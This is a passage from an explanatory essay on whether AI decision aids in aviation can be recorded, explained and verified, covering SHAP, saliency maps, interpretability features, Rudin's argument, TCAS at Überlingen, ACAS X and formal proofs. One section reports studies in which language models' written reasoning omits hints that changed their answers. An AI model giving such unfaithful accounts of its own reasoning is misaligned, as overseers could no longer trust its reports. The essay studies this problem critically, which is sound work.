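A designer could combine all the reduced forms. With the settings in the table, they would take up about 99 GB, less than 2% of the uncompressed video. Investigators would then have a continuous but imperfect record of the whole period, and exact images of the moments that triggered an event.

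### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots and autonomous systems should have the equivalent of a flight recorder. It would continuously record their sensor data and relevant internal status, so that people could discover how and why a robot caused an accident.

The meaning of "internal status" is less clear for a learned model. A neural network produces thousands or millions of intermediate numbers for each input. Storing them would add little, because anyone with the model and its inputs can recalculate them, apart from small rounding differences. They are also no easier to interpret than the model's parameters. The box would be most useful for preserving the inputs and the model's version.

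Winfield and Jirotka also wanted the box to help establish accountability and responsibility, which are outside the scope of a safety investigation under Annex 13. If aviation adopted the box, somebody would have to decide whether courts and employers, as well as investigators, could use its recordings.

### Who can run the model?

Even with a complete record, investigators may have to rely on the supplier to run the model, as the ATSB relied on Airbus's simulations after Qantas flight 72. EASA's recording objectives would require the applicant to provide tools for reading the data, but not a copy of the model that others could run.

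EU Regulation 996/2010 gives safety investigators free access to relevant records held by aircraft manufacturers, operators, maintenance organisations and air navigation service providers, among others. It doesn't separately name companies that supply or host AI models for these organisations. An investigator might therefore have to obtain a model through a customer that has never had a copy of it.

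Draft EU rules would give the European Commission much fuller access when it evaluates general-purpose AI models. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the Commission could ask for source code, the model's parameters and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It could also require the company to switch off logging that would track what the Commission did. The draft does not give accident investigators a similar power, which would let them run tests without the supplier monitoring them.

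Suppliers can reasonably object that a model contains trade secrets, and that a leaked copy could help an attacker find its weaknesses. One answer is to deposit a sealed copy of each version, together with the software needed to run it, with an authority or another trusted organisation. Investigators would open it only after an accident.

This would protect the supplier's secrets but could make the findings hard to challenge. If only the investigators and the supplier can run the model, the airline and the controllers have to trust what they are told about it. The investigators could at least publish what they changed in each run and what the model then advised, and let the other parties propose further runs.

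### Recording people at work

The most useful records for a replay also describe how somebody did their job. If a log records when advice appeared and when the controller accepted it, a manager could use it to rank controllers by response time, placing one who took six seconds above a colleague who took 15.

Flight crews have long opposed cameras in the cockpit for similar reasons. The NTSB has recommended cockpit image recorders since 2000, and pilots' unions in the United States have resisted them. The BEA also recommended the recorders and called for very strict rules on who may view the images. ICAO's standards allow designers to leave the heads and shoulders of seated pilots out of the picture.

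The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that pilots' data should not be used to punish them or be exploited commercially, and that others should use it only with pilots' specific collective consent. The association also wants AI systems to be open to scrutiny when they fail. These demands conflict if the evidence of a failure includes the pilot's response.

Designers can reduce the conflict by recording less about the person. A log of what the screen displayed and which buttons the controller pressed is smaller than a video and less intrusive. Neither the log nor a camera pointed at the screen would show whether the controller looked at the advice before accepting it. To find out, the provider would have to film the controller's face or track their eyes, and staff would have much stronger grounds to refuse that.

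Access can also depend on the purpose. An applicant looking for drift needs the inputs and outputs but no names. A safety office can study how often controllers reject the tool's advice by type of traffic, without comparing individuals. Investigators need to connect the advice with the person who received it, but only after an accident or incident. In its guide to record-keeping under the EU's AI Act, the appliedAI Institute advises organisations to define who can see the logs and under what conditions.

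Removing names gives controllers limited protection, because a duty roster may show who was handling flight A at 14:07. EASA wants recording to start automatically whenever the system runs, so a controller could not refuse it, even for one shift. Before the tool goes into service, staff and their employer would have to agree on who may see the data.

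## Do current explanation methods give the real reason for a decision?

Replaying flight A's case with different inputs can show which changes would have altered the advice. Other methods produce an explanation directly, and some work on almost any model. Most describe something true about the model's behaviour, but they can still omit or misstate what produced a particular recommendation.

The table applies the main methods to the conflict tool. The outputs are invented.

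| Method | What goes in | What it computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The case, the model and a set of other cases for comparison | Each input's share of the difference from the average output | "Closing speed +0.35, wind +0.25" |
| Saliency map | The case and the model's parameters | How much the output would change if each pixel or number changed slightly | A heat map or bar chart |
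| Counterfactual | The case and a model that someone can run | A small change that would alter the output | "If flight C climbed at 900 feet a minute, the tool would change flight B's level" |
| Surrogate model | Many cases and the model's output for each | A simpler model that imitates the original | A short set of rules or weights |
| Model interpretable by design | The case alone | The advice itself, by steps a person can follow | The rule that produced the advice |
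| Analysis of internal representations | The numbers inside the network as it runs | Patterns that seem to match concepts, and the effect of altering them | "A pattern linked to slow climbs was active" |
| Reason written by a language model | The case and a request for a reason | A likely sequence of words | "Flight B's other levels are occupied" |

If a model is interpretable by design, the explanation is the calculation itself. Explanations from other methods need to be checked against the model. This is easiest for a counterfactual, because anyone who can run the model can make the change it describes and see whether the advice changes. But several changes might alter the same advice, and a display that shows only one may lead people to think it was the only reason.

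Surrogates are harder to check. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME, a common method that fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for altered versions of a single case. The decision tree in the TAPAS exercise was also a surrogate. A surrogate can predict a tool's advice well while relying on different inputs. For example, if the tool used an aircraft's weight, a surrogate might do nearly as well using the aircraft's destination, which is closely linked to weight.

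Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Their model depended on race, so they concluded that COMPAS did too. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

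### What SHAP calculates

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution method, which borrows a formula from game theory. Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this case's output and the average output. The share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

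Here *F* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The part in large brackets is the change in that average when input *i* also becomes known. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is the average change over every order in which the inputs could become known.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of a conflict from two inputs, closing speed and wind, and its prediction is 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with closing speed alone, 0.20 with wind alone and 0.70 with both.

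| Order | Closing speed adds | Wind adds |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed, then wind | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Wind, then closing speed | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two attributions add up to 0.60, the rise from 0.10 to 0.70. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only division that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the full change, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when the model is changed so that the input has at least as much effect. Meeting these conditions makes the division consistent but doesn't guarantee that it describes how the model reached 0.70.

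In this case, the averages don't show how the two factors interact. Closing speed alone adds 0.20 and wind alone adds 0.10, while the remaining 0.30 appears only when both are present. SHAP splits that 0.30 equally between them, so it would give the same attributions for a different model that always added 0.35 for closing speed and 0.25 for wind. If the wind dropped to normal, the risk would fall to 0.30 in the first model but only to 0.45 in the second. Someone deciding whether to wait for the wind to drop would need to know which model they had.

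The attributions also depend on the choice of comparison flights. Suppose an analyst compares the same flight only with flights on equally windy days. The average predicted risk for the comparison flights is now 0.20, so closing speed gets 0.50 and wind gets nothing, even though the flight, the model and the predicted risk of 0.70 are unchanged.

Neither set of numbers shows what causes conflicts. If the model was trained on faulty wind data, it might predict a higher risk on windy days even though the real risk was no higher. SHAP would correctly show that wind raised the prediction, but a safety office that took wind to be a cause of conflicts would try to fix the wrong thing.

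Real models have more inputs, and 30 inputs can form more than a billion groups, so the software has to approximate. One shortcut treats the inputs as independent, but it can run the model on impossible flights, such as a short trip with the fuel for a long one. Accounting for the correlations between inputs avoids this, but an input the model doesn't use can then get credit because it helps predict one the model does use.

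### SHAP on Australian occurrence records

In *Explainable Supervised Learning Models for Aviation Predictions in Australia*, Nanyonga, Wasswa and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to 26,262 occurrences in ATSB data from 2003 to 2023. They trained four models to sort the records into accidents, serious incidents and incidents, based on details such as location, fuel type and the kind of flying involved. One model was a neural network, and the other three used simpler methods.

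About 80% of the records were incidents. The models at first reached 74% to 75% accuracy but scored zero on serious incidents. After the researchers generated 16,000 artificial accident records and 17,000 artificial serious-incident records and retrained the models, accuracy rose to between 95.0% and 99.9%. SHAP ranked longitude and latitude among the four most influential inputs for every model.

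The improvement is doubtful. Nanyonga and colleagues write that they tested the models only on real records, but they also describe splitting the balanced dataset at random into training and test sets, which would put artificial records in both. A model could then score well by learning to recognise the artificial records, perhaps because their coordinates followed a different pattern. SHAP would rank location highly whether the model was using that pattern or serious occurrences really did cluster in certain places. A preprint of *Explainable Supervised Learning Models for Aviation Predictions in Australia* adds to the doubt because it reports the same scores for each category as the published paper, but gives the maximum depth of one model's decision trees as 30 instead of 2.

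The researchers say the rankings matched expert expectations, but they report no test of faithfulness and no study of whether investigators or safety staff found the rankings useful. They could easily have compared SHAP's ranking for one of their models, a logistic regression, with the visible weights that model gives its inputs. Even a faithful ranking would have had limited practical use, because a safety office can't act on "longitude" without knowing what happens there.

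### Saliency maps and a simulated aircraft

A convincing saliency map may have little to do with the model. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues erased what trained image-recognition networks had learned by replacing their parameters with random numbers. A map that depends on what the network learned should then change a great deal. Simple gradient maps did, but maps from some popular methods barely changed.

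Rudin also shows two maps of one photograph that look essentially the same, although one marks the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other marks the evidence for a flute. The maps show which parts of the photograph the network used but not how it used them. In a visual traffic-detection system, a map could highlight the same distant speck whether the network classified it as an aircraft or a bird.

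*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) notes that methods also disagree about the same model. The closing-speed example shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake, because each method measures something different. Removing one input at a time from the full case gives 0.50 for closing speed and 0.40 for wind. Adding one at a time to the empty case gives 0.20 and 0.10, and SHAP gives 0.35 and 0.25.

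*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) tried saliency on a model that learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. A simulated aircraft had to cross a grid of 40 by 40 nautical miles without entering a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, a neural network estimated the future reward for turning 5 degrees left, turning 5 degrees right or keeping its heading. The network's six inputs were the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The researchers calculated how sensitive the highest of the three estimates was to each input.

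Mehmeti and colleagues describe a sample flight in which the aircraft reached its target without entering the zone. The zone's coordinates had their greatest influence between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed close by. After that, the target had the most influence. The researchers interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the goal.

The calculation doesn't support a claim that strong. An input that raised all three estimates equally would stand out on the chart without affecting which action the model chose. The zone also seems to have stayed in the same place throughout, so the network couldn't learn what a different position would mean. The researchers don't report changing the inputs that stood out to see whether the turns changed as the map implied, which would have been a simple test of faithfulness. No controllers took part, and with only one aircraft there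 was no separation to maintain. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

### Looking inside the network

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats saliency maps and written reasons as useful clues that do not by themselves explain a model's mechanism. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for that mechanism in the network's internal computations. Many recent studies use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal numbers as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large collection. Researchers name a feature after examining which inputs activate it. In the conflict tool, one might be named "slow climb". They can then alter the feature and see whether the output changes.

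Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies, mostly of language models, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They warn that a feature can have a clear meaning, or help predict the output, without the model using it. For example, the "slow climb" feature might predict the tool's advice only because heavy, slow-climbing aircraft tend to fly long routes, and the tool responds to the route.

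Altering a feature is a stronger test, but it can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which the altered pattern had two parts, one that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output and one that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The alteration passed a signal from the first part to the second, which changed the answer by a route the model did not ordinarily use. The test can also miss a route that the model does use, because blocking it may change nothing if another route leads to the same answer.

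*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which autoencoders received similar interpretability scores whether they were trained on networks with random parameters or on real networks. It also cites a finding that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise concludes that such features are not the only way to break down what the model does. Two laboratories could therefore both do the work properly and still give an accident investigator different lists of features.

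Lamsiyah and colleagues would regard it as weak evidence if a feature is active when the behaviour occurs, and as moderate evidence if altering the feature has the predicted effect. Stronger evidence also requires checking for other routes to the answer and for errors that the autoencoder introduces. This takes a lot of work. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that tracing a language model's computation through a long piece of reasoning is resource-intensive. A conflict tool's network could be much smaller, which would reduce the work but not the ambiguity.

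### When a language model gives the reason

Written reasons are the easiest explanations to read, but a language model generates them the same way as the rest of its text, so they may not be what determined the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may influence the decision.

Researchers often test the reasons a model gives by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint favouring one answer, such as a note that a professor prefers it. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the least faithful model mentioned it 39.7% of the time and the most faithful 89.9%. These figures depend on who or what judges the text. Young cites an earlier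 comparison in which three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Many of these models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and the two can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. An organisation that recorded only the final answers would have no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases.

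Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers. When they sampled repeatedly, one model mentioned a professor's hint at least once within 16 attempts in nearly 90% of cases, but repetition hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or a visual marker.

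An explanation can be accurate but too incomplete to help someone fix a fault. Suppose a model ranks a safety report as minor partly because the airline that sent it usually reports minor problems. An explanation that discusses only the taxiway sign in the report could be accurate, but it would omit the airline's influence on the ranking, which is what the analyst needs to correct.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the best evidence in favour of written reasons. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model might explain its diagnosis of one patient, and the observer would then predict its diagnosis of another who differed in one or two details. The observers were five other language models. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that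 the explanations achieved:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the observers were right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of its answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that its own explanations contain some information an outsider lacks.

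However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should swerve. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve. A controller who relied on the first explanation would have predicted the second decision wrongly.

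Rastogi tested stated reasons more directly. When a model said it rejected an option because the description lacked a certain fact, he added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. This changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did in one of three experimental designs, but not in the other two. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the description already contained the fact. These were small models, and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger ones are better at identifying changes that would reverse their own predictions.

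None of these studies used an aviation tool. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test relies on an indirect measure, and its conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

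To avoid these problems, Rudin proposes using models that people can read for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She disputes the common belief that this reduces accuracy. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person, but a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicted new arrests equally well. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved its results much more by understanding the models well enough to find errors in the data.

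She also points out that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this, so they can't tell how to adjust its score. The controller of flight A has the same problem if they don't know whether a tool has received the pilot's request to avoid a storm. Controllers could learn in training which inputs any tool receives. A readable model would also show them how much each input matters, and therefore how far a missing fact should change the advice.

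The usual reply to Rudin is that some tasks, especially perception, may not allow interpretable models. Most of Rudin's examples use values that are meaningful on their own, such as a person's age. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers, and none of them means much without the others. It is hard to see how a short list of rules could use them to find a distant aircraft against a cloud. Lundberg and Lee also observe that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets.

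Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. She argues that designers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy, and suggests models that compare a new case with known examples. A pilot could look at the examples and judge whether they resemble the object outside. But if a learned network decides which examples are similar, part of the decision remains unexplained.

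Aviation can sometimes avoid this choice by dividing the task. A neural network could find the aircraft in the image, and written rules could decide whether to turn. Investigators would then have a record of what passed between the two, as they did after the Tempe crash. Rudin's argument is strongest for the tool that advised turning flight A, because it receives positions, speeds and weights, which all have clear meanings. A readable model could still be wrong, or grow too large to follow, as few people could follow a decision tree with 5,000 branches even if they could see every branch.

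### What suits a controller, an analyst and an investigator

The controller needs an explanation they can check on the radar screen within seconds. The circles in Project Bluebird work because they come from the agent's own account of which aircraft matter, and Procter and colleagues found that they helped controllers diagnose the agent's behaviour. A counterfactual such as "level change possible if flight D leaves" would also work if the software had run the tool to confirm it. "Closing speed +0.35" gives the controller nothing to check on the screen. A fluent sentence from a language model could be worse, because the controller has no time to find out whether it is misleading.

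A safety analyst can use attributions across thousands of cases to find possible faults in a model, such as climb predictions that barely depend on the aircraft's weight. The analyst still has to count the errors to confirm a fault, so the attributions only have to be good enough to suggest where to look. For a tool that ranks reports, a written reason can help the analyst decide what to read next, but it can't replace reading the report.

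A plausible but false explanation is most damaging to an investigator, who also has the time to test it. The best way to start is to replay the recorded case with controlled changes and examine any readable rules in the system. If the replay leaves two possible mechanisms, analysing the network's internal features may help to choose between them, and a second team should preferably repeat the analysis. The investigator should treat any reason shown on the controller's screen as evidence of what the controller was told, whether or not it was the real reason for the advice.

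## Can demonstrated accuracy replace an explanation?

Since current explanation methods can't reliably give the real reason for a recommendation, aviation regulators could ask for evidence of performance instead. A tool that has kept aircraft apart in millions of tests may well be safer than one that gives clear reasons for worse advice.

### The case for accuracy, and the replies

People often can't report the real reasons for their decisions. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge argues that neural networks are easier to explain than people, who may act on gut feeling and justify it afterwards. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, writes that professionals also routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and undervalue actuarial methods, which calculate an answer from statistics. On this view, it is unfair to demand reasons from a model when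 a person who performs worse can't give them either.

However, aviation relies on examinations, standard procedures and colleagues who can question a controller's decisions, rather than on controllers' accounts of their own thinking. Controllers can also use information that nobody planned for, such as a pilot's request to avoid a storm. Two controllers rarely share exactly the same weakness, whereas all copies of a model do.

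Medicine offers a stronger argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They accepted both drugs because patients improved. Trusting a plausible explanation has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong.

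This argument works best where nobody understands the causes well. Engineers know a great deal about how aircraft climb and turn, so they can often recognise a bad reason. Clinical trials also count fairly common outcomes, while aviation disasters are rare.

Accuracy can also mislead when a model learns from outcomes that people changed by intervening. One neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in its data because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. Similarly, a model trained on recorded traffic might rate converging flights as low risk because controllers nearly always separate them. Its predictions would be accurate only while controllers kept intervening.

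The last argument is that delay leads to preventable deaths. If a new system would prevent one fatal accident every five years, waiting ten years for an explanation would allow two accidents that the system would have prevented. This is a serious objection to a blanket requirement for explanations. But the estimate of lives saved has to come from the same disputed tests, and regulators can permit limited use while they collect more evidence. One proposal would let regulators count a net safety benefit in a system's favor.

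When a person uses the tool, their combined accuracy is what matters. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. In an invented example, one conflict tool is wrong 1% of the time and controllers catch a fifth of its errors, so they accept a wrong recommendation 0.8% of the time. Another tool is wrong 1.5% of the time, but its explanations help controllers catch three-fifths of its errors, so they accept a wrong recommendation 0.6% of the time. The less accurate tool is then safer. Researchers have hardly tested whether explanations help controllers this much.

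### Commands that pilots obey without reasons

Pilots already follow the advice of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) without an explanation. TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, issues a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb, climb".

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS chooses which command to give the pilot. TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines to estimate how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both figures are small, it simulates a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate that gives enough separation. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two units coordinate so that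 one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

A crew with seconds to respond can't usefully check this reasoning. Crews also now have a clear rule to follow, which not all of them had in 2002.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing tracks at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigator BFU, reconstructs the last minute before they collided. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend because of crossing traffic. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

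The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the command to climb. The instructor in charge replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, and both aircraft kept descending until they collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

The controller's instruction was wrong but came with a reason, crossing traffic, while TCAS announced only "climb, climb". According to the BFU, the Tupolev crew failed to take into account that the other aircraft had very probably received the opposite command. Pilots can learn this in training, so nobody needs to explain it during the emergency.

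The crew also needed to know which command took priority. In 1997, ICAO circulated training guidance that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller's instructions. But the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU listed incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident, along with the Zurich centre's tolerance of one-person night shifts.

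UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now explicitly requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

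Such a rule would not suit the tool that recommended turning flight A. The controller had eight minutes and might have had information the tool lacked, and the tool could not coordinate its advice with another aircraft.

Engineers, unlike pilots, did need to know why TCAS behaved as it did. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) explains that version 7.0, which both aircraft carried, failed to reverse its commands when two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that reversing the Boeing's command from a descent to a climb would have prevented the collision. Eight more such cases occurred in European airspace in the next five years. Version 7.1 detects this pattern and can reverse the command if at least ten seconds have passed since the first command and at least four seconds remain. Engineers could fix this because they could read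 the rules and find the flaw.

### How ACAS X chooses a command

The FAA has funded a successor, ACAS X, since 2009. Its engineers did not write rules for when to climb or descend. They used a computer to calculate the best command for each situation, in four steps:

1. They built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how quickly pilots respond, with a separate model of sensor errors.
2. They set costs. A near mid-air collision has a very high cost, while issuing, strengthening or reversing a command has a small one.
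3. A computer divided the possible situations into as many as 10 million states and calculated the expected cost of each command in each state, working backwards from the moment of a potential collision.
4. They stored the results in a table. In flight, the software estimates every second which states the aircraft may be in and uses the table to find the command with the lowest expected cost.

The calculation in the third step is called dynamic programming. In simplified form, the expected cost of command *a* in state *s* is

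$$J(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}J(s',a')$$

Here *c*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost, and *P* is the probability that the aircraft will be in state *s′* at the next step. The last term is the cost of the best command from there, which the computer has already calculated because it works backwards. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB.

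Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near collision and 100 to a command. If the chance of a near collision is 3% without a command and 0.5% with a climb, the expected penalty is 300 for no command and 100 + 50 = 150 for a climb, so the system commands a climb. If the chances were 1% and 0.2%, the expected penalties would be 100 and 100 + 20 = 120, so the system would wait. These penalties are invented, but an engineer could use this kind of calculation to explain why the system did not alert.

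Nobody chose the individual entries in the table, just as nobody chooses a neural network's individual parameters. But each entry has a clear meaning, and an engineer can recalculate it from the model and the costs, both of which people chose and can dispute.

Engineers can also plot the table. In a simplified version, Kochenderfer and colleagues found a notch where the system delayed its alert even though another aircraft was at almost the same altitude. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The system waited because the aircraft might soon drift above or below the other one, and it might have to reverse an early command. The plot also showed no alerts in the last five seconds, because the simplified model assumed that pilots always took exactly five seconds to respond. When the researchers allowed for faster responses, alerts appeared there too.

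### Testing it against TCAS

An explanation based on the model is only as good as the model, so engineers still had to test the system. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe four sources of test cases:

- radar recordings of more than 100,000 encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert
- artificial encounters generated to match the statistics of real traffic
- simulations of particular procedures, some with deliberate mistakes by pilots or controllers
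- rare and difficult encounters designed to stress the system

The early prototype issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. The article gives its safety improvement as 47% in one place and 54% in another. The published risk ratios, which compare the chance of a near mid-air collision with and without each system, were 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, so the ratio for ACAS X was about 46% lower.

The prototype did worse on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where it issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS. The researchers could explain this, because they had left such approaches out of the model. Testing revealed the problem, and the researchers knew where to look for a remedy because they knew how they had built the table.

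EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) tested a later version, ACAS Xa, on simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The safety benefit was 16% to 24% greater than with TCAS when pilots followed their commands, and about 47% greater when one pilot did not, as at Überlingen. The number of commands fell by about 60%.

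TCAS was slightly more effective than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had collision avoidance systems. ACAS Xa also issued commands in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The missing commands all involved aircraft that were converging very slowly, and the simulations found no loss of safety. EUROCONTROL still recommended telling pilots about this in training, because a crew who saw another aircraft nearby and heard nothing might think the system had failed.

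The 30 billion hours are also not fully independent evidence, because EUROCONTROL generated the encounters from a model based on just over 12 million hours of radar data. That is about one recorded hour for every 2,500 simulated ones. If the model leaves out a kind of encounter, running it for longer won't show how the system handles it. The model did not explicitly include future operations, so EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring the system in service. ACAS Xa has been approved for use in Europe since March 2025, but in April 2025 EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly there.

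### What a mathematical proof adds

Tests cover only the cases that somebody runs. Formal verification proves that a stated property holds in every case within a defined set, so it can rule out failures in cases that nobody tested.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives a safety theorem for a model of ACAS X:

$$(\mathit{init}\wedge L)\rightarrow\bigl[\bigl((\mathit{advisory};\,?L\,\cup\,\mathit{skip});\,\mathit{acc};\,\mathit{motion}\bigr)^{*}\bigr]\,\mathit{nocol}$$

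*L* means that the current command is safe to follow without any further command, and *init* covers some basic starting conditions. The square brackets describe a cycle that can repeat any number of times. In each cycle, the system either issues a new command that satisfies *L* or keeps the old one, the pilot accelerates the aircraft, and both aircraft move. By the theorem, no collision can follow if the starting conditions hold.

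The proof depends on assumptions such as how quickly the pilot reacts. It applies to commands that satisfy *L*, so someone has to check separately that the real table issues only those. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends this work to two pilots who see the situation differently and may get in each other's way, as the Überlingen crews did.

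Neural networks are harder to verify. The best-known case is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft. This version used 45 small networks to imitate a lookup table that was too large for some aircraft computers. Each network had 300 units called ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit therefore has two cases, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units, which limits what a solver can check (*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, 2018).

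*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids checking most of these combinations. It searches for an input that would violate the property. It lets a unit's input and output disagree temporarily, repairs them later, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. The search either finds a violating input, which gives engineers an example of the failure, or shows that none exists, which proves the property. This method could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

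One property was that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was nearby, directly ahead and approaching. A proof of this is valuable, but it doesn't show why the network prefers a left turn to a right one, and it doesn't cover situations outside the stated distances and angles.

Suppose engineers proved that the conflict tool never recommends a turn that it predicts will bring two aircraft too close together. The aircraft would still have lost separation when the tool turned flight A towards flight C. The tool predicted that flight C would be 2,200 feet above, so the turn would have satisfied the proven property.

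Researchers have since extended these methods to other kinds of network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, presents a framework for convolutional networks, which developers often use for images. Newer tools can verify some much larger networks, but often only for narrow properties, such as whether small changes in brightness could alter the network's output for one image. If a network detects other aircraft in camera images, engineers would want to prove that it never misses a visible one. They would first need a formula that defines which combinations of millions of pixel values show an aircraft, and nobody knows how to write it.

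### Three billion hours

If neither a proof nor an explanation is available, engineers can still try to show by testing that failures are rare enough. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *p* per hour and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *T* hours is then e^(−*pT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the engineers must run the system without failure for long enough that this chance falls to 5%:

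$$e^{-pT}\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad T\ge\frac{-\ln 0.05}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

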